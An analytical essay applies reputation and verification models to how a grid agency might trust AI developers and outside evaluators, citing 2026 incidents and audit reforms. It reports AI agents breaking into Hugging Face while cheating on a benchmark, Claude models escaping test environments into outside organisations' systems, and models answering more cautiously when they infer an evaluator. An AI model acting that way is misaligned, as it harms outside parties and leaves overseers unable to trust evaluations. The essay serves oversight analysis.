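Kido and Ohtsubo point out that a trading platform can increase the penalty by monitoring sellers more closely or making bad feedback easier to see. They also cite medieval Mediterranean merchants, who collectively refused to employ any agent who had cheated one of them. Hospitals, utilities and the grid agency could agree to tell one another about breaches and treat a breach against one as a breach against all, but someone would still have to notice the breach.

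Certification can't always replace reputation, because a jump in capability may also make checks more expensive. In the model, a certificate costs 0.2. If more complicated systems raised that to 0.4, a seller with a good product worth 1.2 would keep 0.80 after paying for a certificate. It would get 0.86 from an uncertified claim, which buyers would think about 72% likely to be true. The seller would therefore skip the certificate, leaving buyers with a 28% chance that the claim is false.

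### A developer may stop needing its customers' trust

Reputation deters misconduct only if the developer expects to need its reputation later. Suppose developer A earns 5 million a year from careful work and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. Its future income is then worth 45 million to it today. A won't risk that to save 10 million by skipping tests if customers would find out.

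Now suppose A thinks it has a 30% chance each year of getting so far ahead of its rivals that customers will have nowhere else to go. After that, its income won't depend on what customers think of its conduct. Only the income it earns before then is at risk, and that is worth about 8.5 million, so A gains by skipping the tests. In this example, A skips the tests once it puts the yearly chance above about 26%.

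Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled the problem of deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. A person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or performing useful services. But in some situations it is in that person's interest to exploit that credibility.

A large new task can create such a situation. Suppose A would save 50,000 by skipping tests on a hospital job and 30 million by skipping them on the grid, and it values its reputation at 10 million. If A is an opportunist, it will do every hospital job properly, just as a committed developer would, and then skip tests on the grid.

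Expecting a decisive lead could also make a developer more careful. A scandal might cause regulators to restrict A or its best engineers to leave, and A could then lose its lead. The danger comes from a developer that expects its lead to put it beyond punishment. The agency can't observe that expectation directly, but it might worry if A lost interest in renewing its contracts.

### The agency may know less about every candidate

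A capability jump can widen the range of possible results even if it leaves the average unchanged. In the example of the favoured-agent rule described earlier, Developer A could rate from 6 to 10, Developer B from 2 to 10, and each check cost 0.5. The agency hired A without a check unless B claimed a rating above 8.

Suppose the new agents could turn out to be extremely useful or worthless. The agency now thinks A could rate anywhere from 0 to 16 and B anywhere from 0 to 12, with every value equally likely. The averages are still 8 and 6, so A is still the favourite, but B can now trigger a check by claiming more than 4.

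| | Before the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| How often the rule leads to a check | 25% | 67% |
| How often B wins | 19% | 33% |
| Average result of hiring A without considering B | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Average result of always checking the higher claim | 7.83 | 9.00 |
| Average result of the favoured-agent rule | 8.17 | 9.11 |

After the jump in capability, hiring A without a check is clearly the worst of the three options, because B is now much more likely to be far better than A. The agency's average estimate of A's work hasn't fallen, but it is a weaker reason to hire A without a check.

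If only A's agents changed, A, the agency's trusted supplier, would go from favourite to challenger. B, still between 2 and 10, would have the higher score under the rule despite its lower average. A would still win about 59% of the time, but only by making a high enough claim and passing a check.

These calculations assume that the agency knows how likely each value is, which it probably won't just after a jump. In *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022) adapted the favoured-agent rule for buyers who don't know these probabilities. Such a buyer wants the best average result under the least favourable probabilities that fit what it knows. Many rules do equally well by that standard, so Bayrak and colleagues looked for rules that no other rule could improve on in some cases without doing worse in others.

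If the buyer knows only each candidate's range, it should favour the candidate with the highest minimum value and use that minimum as the threshold. If it also knows the averages, it should favour the candidate with the highest average, but the threshold depends on whether the candidates' values could be related. The table applies these rules to the agency after the jump. The last column assumes, for comparison, that B is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 12.

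| What the agency knows | What B must claim to trigger a check | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ranges | More than 0.5 | 96% |
| The ranges and averages, but not whether the values are related | More than 16.5, which is impossible | Never |
| The ranges and averages, and that the values are unrelated | More than 8.5 | 29% |

In the middle row, surprisingly, an agency that wants to avoid bad results checks nobody. This is because B might do well only when A does even better, and then every check would waste money. But that rule requires the agency to be sure of A's average, and a capability jump may make it unsure of that average. The top row is a safer guide until the agency has seen how the new agents perform.

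Under the rules that Bayrak and colleagues propose, the choice of favourite also doesn't depend on how hard each developer is to check. A developer therefore couldn't become the favourite by making itself harder to check, as it could under the original rule.

### An honest developer may not know what its agents did

An honest developer can report only the breaches it notices. Suppose there is a 20% chance each quarter that A's agents exceed their permissions, and A reports every breach it finds. If A notices 90% of breaches, there is about a 2% chance that a breach occurred in a quarter with no report. If the new agents are harder to follow and A notices only 40%, that chance is about 13%. The lack of a report is then weaker evidence that no breach occurred, and a larger penalty for lying wouldn't help because A already reports everything it finds.

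An incident in 2026 shows how this can happen. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another research group. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack, according to a report covered by AFP (*Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, 2026).

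The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Developer A has promised to report any breach within a day. In OpenAI's position, it would have broken that promise without lying, because it would have learned of the breach a week after the attack ended.

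Anthropic's Claude models also got out of test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off and entered outside organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, and that the tests went back to April. Those dates don't show how much of the delay came from failing to notice the intrusions and how much from investigating them before disclosing them. The difference matters to anyone judging Anthropic's honesty, though the affected organisations might not care much about it.

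The agency should therefore treat such incidents as strong evidence that capable developers can lose track of their agents, but as weaker evidence about whether those developers tell the truth. A company that discloses an intrusion nobody else had linked to it may deserve some credit. In A's contract, the agency should set a deadline for reporting a breach once A discovers it, and separately require A to be able to discover breaches within a set time.

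The incidents also don't show that ordinary customers face the same risk. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI's agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's setup. Anthropic likewise considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Both are the companies' own findings, and the agency can't tell from them which setup its grid agents would resemble more. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If it lowered the rate from one task in 100 to one in 10,000, agents making 3,650 repairs a year would still cause about one such incident every three years.

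A developer may also have a good record with ordinary customers but serious problems inside the company, where agents run under different conditions. METR has proposed investigating incidents by reading agents' transcripts, interviewing staff and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. Unlike Developer A's customer references, such an investigation would help show whether a breach was an isolated failure.

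### How reputations survive when developers change

The possibility of change can also help to sustain reputations. Outsiders eventually work out a developer's type if it never changes. If it might change, they can never be completely certain of it, so a developer with a good record has to keep earning their trust, and one with a bad record has some hope of regaining it.

*Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) models this for governments. Households decide whether to produce goods. A trustworthy government taxes these goods at a fixed rate, while an opportunistic one can either do the same or confiscate everything. Occasionally, one type replaces the other without households knowing.

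An opportunistic government can't confiscate in every period in equilibrium. If households expected it to, a single period of good behaviour would convince them that the government was trustworthy, so it would gain by behaving well once. It can't behave well in every period either, because households would then trust it whatever it had done in the past, and it could confiscate without losing their trust. After a betrayal, it therefore behaves well in some periods and confiscates in others, unpredictably, while trust recovers slowly. Phelan concludes that governments that have recently betrayed households are more likely to do so again than governments that have gone a long time without a betrayal.

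Mailath and Samuelson adapt this model to a firm and its customers. Suppose the agency trusts Developer A with important work only if it thinks careful work is at least 50% likely. Each quarter there is a 10% chance that A changes enough internally to become, in effect, a new company, and half of these new companies are committed to being careful. A cares a lot about its future income. The table shows what happens after A cuts corners and the agency finds out.

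| Careful quarters since the lapse | Agency's estimate that A is committed | Chance that an opportunist is careful | Overall chance of careful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | 42% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| 4 or more | 95% | 0% | 95% |

After a lapse, A regains the agency's full trust within a year if it is careful every quarter. But if A is an opportunist, it cuts corners as soon as it has that trust again. Even after a long run of careful quarters, A may have changed since the last one, so the agency can never be more than 95% sure that A is careful. Reputation persists in this model, but it doesn't keep the grid safe, because a trusted developer occasionally turns out to be an opportunist.

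Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, also studied a long-lived player who might be replaced without outsiders noticing. They found that, under certain conditions, a patient player can earn nearly its Stackelberg payoff (what it would earn if everyone believed its promises) from any point in the game, whatever has happened before. Because a replacement is always possible, outsiders can never rule out that they are dealing with a committed type, so the player always has a reason to try to convince them that they are.

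In Mailath and Samuelson's account, the guarantee depends on

−(1 − *d*) × ln((1 − *λ*) × *μ*) − ln *λ*

where *d* is how much the player values the next round compared with this one, *λ* is the chance that it isn't replaced after a round, and *μ* is the chance that a new player is committed. The closer the result is to zero, the closer the guaranteed earnings are to the full Stackelberg payoff.

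With *d* at 0.99 and *μ* at 0.5, a 1% chance of replacement gives about 0.06. A one-in-a-billion chance gives 0.21, because outsiders can then become almost certain that they face an opportunist. A 30% chance gives 0.38, and most of that would remain however patient the player was. Occasional changes can therefore support a reputation, but the guarantee would be weak if every round carried a 30% chance of a capability jump that made the agency judge A afresh. The guarantee also concerns the developer's earnings, which needn't come from careful work.

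In another, more encouraging model that Mailath and Samuelson describe, customers fear that the firm is inept, meaning that it never makes an effort. A competent firm works hard to show that it isn't inept, and it has to keep doing so because customers always suspect that a new firm may have taken over. There is an equilibrium in which it always works hard, as long as the effort doesn't cost too much. After a capability jump, a careful developer may similarly work harder to prove that it can still control its agents. But if controlling them has become much more expensive, it may stop trying.

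### Growth and the pauses of 2026

A jump in capability that increases temptation may also increase what a developer has to lose, so the result depends on which grows faster. If the value of a good reputation in the card-market model doubled along with the value of the task, reputation could support claims up to about 1.43, and a buyer could again safely rely on the seller's word for a task worth 1.2.

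Growth also makes future income worth more to a developer. In the earlier example, a developer that valued next year's income at 70% of this year's needed a yearly profit of 4.3 million to give up a 10 million saving. If it expects its profit to grow by 30% a year, about 1 million is enough. Reputation can therefore be fairly strong in a booming industry, but only if the growth comes from customers who would leave after misconduct and the developer expects it to last.

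A developer's future sales also don't measure the harm it could do. If new agents double A's revenue and increase the damage from a blackout tenfold, A has more reason to protect its reputation, but perhaps still far too little from the public's point of view.

Developers did make some sacrifices in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved the public release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic announced its own partial pause in November.

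These decisions are evidence that capable developers still care about their reputations and about safety. But OpenAI paused training after the public had learned of the break-in, when the company had an obvious reason to look responsible. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI responds to problems the public knows about, but the agency also needs to know how it responds to problems the public doesn't know about.

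The shelved release is better evidence, because OpenAI found the problem before customers did and gave up sales over it. It found the problem only because it had tested the model, so even this example of good conduct gives the agency a reason to insist on tests after each jump in capability.

### Starting again with small stakes

The agency can limit the damage from misplaced trust by giving A's new agents minor tasks before important ones. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled two partners who are unsure about each other. They set the stakes of their relationship together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. Watson showed that an equilibrium in which they start small is the only one to satisfy a strong condition on renegotiation.

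Small early stakes can also make opportunists reveal themselves. A research summary on Grantome explains that a party with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while the stakes are still low. In its example of arms reduction, countries rarely sign one huge agreement, because cheating by one would be disastrous for another that kept its word. They usually begin with a few issues and add more later.

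A related paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, analyzes the best outcomes such partners could reach. In these outcomes, partners also generally start small, and the trustworthy separate quickly from the untrustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at the start, which is encouraging for Developer B. The separation is slower under Watson's renegotiation condition, so the agency may learn more slowly if both sides can keep reopening the plan.

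Reputation may not work at all if the stakes start too high. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* examines a three-period game and finds that the agent has no reason to protect its reputation when the first period matters too much compared with later ones. Someone relying on such an agent does best to raise the stakes gradually. A jump in capability can raise them suddenly without anyone planning it. If the agency lets A install its new agents wherever the old ones worked, the stakes go from low to high at once.

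How quickly the stakes rise also affects when an opportunist cuts corners. Suppose it earns a tenth of a job's value by being careful. If it cuts corners, it earns the full value but loses every later job. It values income from the next job at 60% of the same income from this one. If the first job is worth 1 and the next is worth 1.4, cutting corners at once brings 1, while waiting until the next job to do so brings 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.4, or 0.94. The opportunist therefore cuts corners on the small job and reveals itself. If the next job is worth 2, waiting brings 0.1 + 0.6 × 2, or 1.3, so it is careful on the small job and cuts corners on the big one.

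The agency should therefore raise the stakes in modest steps. In this example, each job should be worth less than 1.5 times the last. *Starting Small* reports an experiment in which people played a prisoners' dilemma twice. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. The paper argues that a small first round can increase cooperation if the second round is larger, "but not too much larger".

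Raising the stakes in modest steps won't expose a very patient opportunist. If a developer values the next job's income at 90% of this one's, it will keep behaving well whenever the next job is worth more. Starting small still limits what the agency can lose at each step, but good behaviour on smaller jobs doesn't prove how the developer will behave on the largest ones. The agency also learns nothing from breaches it fails to notice.

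On the grid, the new agents might first suggest repairs for engineers to install, then install them in one small district, and then in larger ones. At ten repairs a day, the agency would see 300 in a month. If none went wrong, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about 1%. If the agency multiplied the stakes by 1.4 at each step, it would need seven increases to raise them tenfold. That makes eight levels, or about eight months at one level a month. If A released a much more capable model every six months, the new agents would be replaced before they reached the highest level. The agency may then do better to keep an older version that it understands.

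### Checking again when capability changes

The agency can also order a new check whenever A's agents become much more capable. In the earlier example, a check costs 6 million and relying on a false promise costs 100 million. When the agency is 95% sure that A is careful, a check is worth only 2.5 million, so the agency can skip it. After the jump in capability, the agency is only about 82% sure, and the same check is worth about 9.3 million, more than its cost.

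One clean result lowers the chance of a false promise from 18.5% to about 10%. A second check would then be worth about 5.1 million, so the agency could stop after the first. But more capable agents could also do more damage. If the possible loss were 300 million, the agency should have paid for a check even when it was 95% sure, and a second check after the jump would be worth about 15 million if it used a different method that could catch what the first one missed.

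The contract should say which changes end A's exemption from checks until someone has tested the new agents. An annual audit wouldn't work as well, because A might release a much more capable model a week after the auditors leave. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a danger threshold, so the agency should choose events it can observe for itself. It could require a new check when A replaces the underlying model or asks for wider permissions. It could also keep a private set of grid tasks that A's current agents can't do, and require a check when new agents start to succeed at them.

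A may object that this penalises it for improving its product. The agency can reduce the problem by letting the old agents keep working during the check, so that A keeps earning. The agency should also agree the rules with A before awarding the contract, while A still has a reason to accept them.

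## Whether outside evaluators deserve more trust than developers

A new check on Developer A's agents helps only if the agency can trust the auditor. The agency usually can't repeat an auditor's work, so it has to judge the auditor by past conduct, much as it judged A.

The check on A's promise about permissions was worth about 3.8 million when the agency assumed the auditor was honest. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the auditor would not report a breach it found. The check then exposes a false promise 30% of the time instead of 50%, and is worth only 2.3 million. For Developer B, whose promise was more doubtful, the value falls from 12.5 million to 7.5 million, which is still more than the 6 million the check costs.

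An outside auditor can still be easier to trust than a developer. A developer gains whenever a customer believes its false claim, but an auditor gains only if someone rewards it for supporting that claim. The agency may be able to influence who rewards the auditor. It can also pay another team to repeat a small part of the audit, which costs much less than a second full audit.

### How Gujarat got honest reports from its auditors

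In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

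The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, moved to the new arrangement, and the rest carried on as before. Each plant in the new arrangement was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

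Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false passes by about 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

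Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more honestly where the new terms applied. The improvement therefore came from the terms rather than from better auditors, which an agency would have missed if it had asked only about an auditor's character.

Back-checks can be a serious threat to dishonest auditors even when they cover only a small share of readings. If an auditor falsified ten readings, there was an 89% chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of those measurements.

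The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The same changes would be harder to make for AI. Pollution has a legal limit and a second team can measure it again, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model was deceiving anyone. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and AI has few. But a developer could at least keep the exact version of the model and the logs that an evaluator used, so that someone else could repeat some of the tests.

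### When an evaluator's good name isn't enough

Auditors might stay honest without such reforms if they expected to lose business when caught being dishonest. Credit rating agencies relied on this argument for years, then gave high ratings to complicated mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In *Rating the Raters* (2009), Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet worked out when the argument fails.

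In their model, an agency may be honest or an opportunist, and it earns its fee only if it gives a good rating. They found that reputation keeps an opportunist honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main business, it is sometimes too lenient, and always too lenient once its reputation is good enough. Trust can then build up for years and collapse after a failure.

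A simpler example shows why other income helps. Suppose an evaluator assesses one system a year, earning 2 million for a favourable report and nothing for an unfavourable one. Half of the systems deserve a favourable report, so an honest evaluator earns 1 million a year on average. The evaluator values next year's income at 90% of this year's. A false report has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would put the evaluator out of business.

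The evaluator's future income is worth 9 million to it. A false report brings in 2 million now and carries an expected loss of 0.9 million, so an opportunistic evaluator will lie. If the evaluator also earned a little over 1.2 million a year from other work that a scandal would destroy, the expected loss would rise to 2 million and it would have reason to be honest.

Mathis and colleagues suggested that a central platform, rather than the issuer, should pay the rating agency, which resembles what Gujarat did. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has also compared AI audits to bond ratings. She wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

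Pooled money wouldn't solve the whole problem, because AI evaluators also depend on developers for access, without which they have nothing to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her they have to be careful so companies will let them back in. The example above would work the same way if next year's access replaced the 2 million.

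### Paying for vigilance

Governments could pay auditors but could easily reward the wrong thing. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a market in which AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. They used evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common. They warned against bounties, which reward a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour, because companies learn how much effort each regulator makes and adjust to it.

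Suppose a careful auditor spends 1 on each audit and would catch 90% of unsafe companies, while a careless one spends nothing and catches 20%. Companies know which kind they face and behave safely only with the careful one. If auditors receive a bounty of 10 for each unsafe company they catch, the careful auditor loses 1 per audit because it never finds anything. The careless one earns an average of 2 per audit because its clients are all unsafe and it catches 20% of them.

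Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. Suppose the pay is 5 and a careful auditor keeps 4 after costs. If the government discovers every miss, a careless auditor gets paid only 20% of the time, averaging 1. The careful auditor earns more if the government discovers more than a quarter of the misses. Below that, carelessness pays better again, so the government still needs something like Gujarat's back-checks.

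Users can also discipline regulators. Zainab Alalawi and colleagues added users to a similar model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024). When governments could recognise and reward good regulators, some safe development and some trust emerged, provided the AI wasn't too risky for users. When users trusted AI only if its regulator was effective, regulators did their job and companies built safe systems, as long as regulation didn't cost too much.

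That second result holds only if users can tell an effective regulator from an ineffective one. The grid agency might be able to do this with some effort, but the households it supplies probably couldn't. Neither model estimates how real companies behave, though the warning about bounties depends only on developers knowing who is auditing them.

### What AI companies promised in September

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late testing couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, adds that some risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which tests of the finished model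 don't reveal.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include testing models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled what evaluators should see, how they should report, or who should fund them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but believes funding should eventually come "from pooled or government sources".

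Accenture was already doing business with Anthropic. The two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. On the day Anthropic announced its choice, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter that objected to arrangements of this kind. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

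- Evaluators have editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the company, and their pay doesn't depend on their findings.
- Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect certain interests, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time.
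- Companies can't punish evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators get the access that the company gives its own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business, because Anthropic can punish it for an honest report by taking away joint work that has nothing to do with safety. The argument of Mathis and colleagues counts partly in Accenture's favour, since it earns most of its money elsewhere and a scandal could damage that business. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the agreement isn't exclusive and that Anthropic said it would add other evaluators. Outsiders might then be able to compare Accenture's reports with theirs.

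### What OpenAI's evaluators can see and publish

In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, they include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but a company could also use it to hold back embarrassing news.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. The table draws on the companies' terms as reported in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

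| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview, and can withhold information for security or trade secrecy |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and error, and the systems that monitor models | OpenAI has to agree to the access, and the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
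| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research tries to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, an approach it set out in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). At OpenAI, it will test claims including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that models haven't tried to subvert them in internal use. A report on such a claim is more useful to a buyer than a general opinion of OpenAI's culture, because the buyer can see what would have counted as failure.

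Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will get Transluce's unredacted findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

The ban on publishing results about internal models seems the most serious restriction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal, and the public wouldn't learn what Transluce found in models like those. A good public report would mostly be evidence about released models, so the grid agency would learn more from it about the agents it can buy than about how well OpenAI controls its internal ones.

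Redactions also make favourable reports less informative. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 20% of models, and developers remove half of these findings without a trace. Readers then see a clean report for 90% of models, and one in nine of those reports hides a problem. If evaluators can disclose that a redaction affected their conclusions, readers can tell those reports from the ones that are actually clean. Transluce and Apollo both negotiated the right to disclose this. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

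Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip, but it may also keep an employee's well-founded worry out of print if the employee has no documents to prove it.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

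OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The three said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise, and Korbak called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise". Former employees know how the company works, but they may resent losing their jobs. Transluce's description of its own access supports their complaint about the terms but doesn't show why OpenAI fired them.

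Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, considered the four assessors good choices and was glad that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but he thought the programme fell short of the pledge. Mother Jones was harsher, and disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The agency can reasonably conclude that the programme is a gain for outside scrutiny but that OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's September promise.

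### Independence without payment

Refusing a developer's money removes one source of pressure. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Transluce is accepting no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs. The Straits Times reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nevertheless questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

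METR's agreements also show that developers can have some control over what it publishes without paying it. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the page. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text. That assessment covered whether the model could speed up AI research, but not whether it would follow its developers' intentions.

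Neither arrangement proves that a company removed anything important. But Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Saurous had little to gain by admitting this, so the remark is fairly good evidence of that pressure.

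Evaluators who work inside a company may also face social pressure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need, above all, access to people. He also worries, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise friends. Both points seem right. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the social pressure, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

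### Voluntary accords and audit laws

Developers can withdraw an invitation to evaluators, so it matters a lot whether a law requires them to let evaluators in. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged at the White House to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the steps as voluntary. A company that ignored the pledge would lose some goodwill and perhaps invite regulation, but it wouldn't automatically face a penalty.

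California signed two laws on AI auditors that month. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 requires auditors who check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law to register with the state from 2029. They can't take on an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved independent verification organisations. An executive order later moved some deadlines forward by about a year.

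But the two laws regulate auditors and don't require any developer to hire one. Developers have some incentive to do so, since an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm. Illinois is going further by requiring audits of large developers from 2028.

The European Union already has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose AI model, evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't easily punish an evaluator the Commission appoints, although the Commission still has to find people able to do the work.

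California may move in the same direction. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from four experts, who propose independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They also want the state to be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. CalMatters reports several proposals that address the problems described above:

- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that wasn't independent or skilled enough.
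- State officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer chose them.
- Existing protections for AI whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

Assigning auditors would copy one of the main features of the Gujarat experiment, but these are only recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but the legislature could still weaken or reject the recommendations.

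Compulsory audits also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy a law. Evaluators may then struggle to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test their models for show when no law requires them to do better. Back-checks would help with both problems because they measure whether an audit was accurate as well as whether it took place.

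### Whether evaluators can do the job

An honest evaluator can still miss a problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

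In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty, because evaluators have to follow everything an agent did in case it may have reached the right result by a forbidden shortcut. They say that testing some agents on a single cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits, before counting the engineers' time. They add that the tools evaluators use to read the records need evaluating too.

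Test results may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. In August, Transluce found that advanced models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is, and tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked at an AI company. Some older models revealed this inference in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, according to Krywko. The effects were small on average, but they matter because an honest report would be misleading if a model behaved better for evaluators than for customers.

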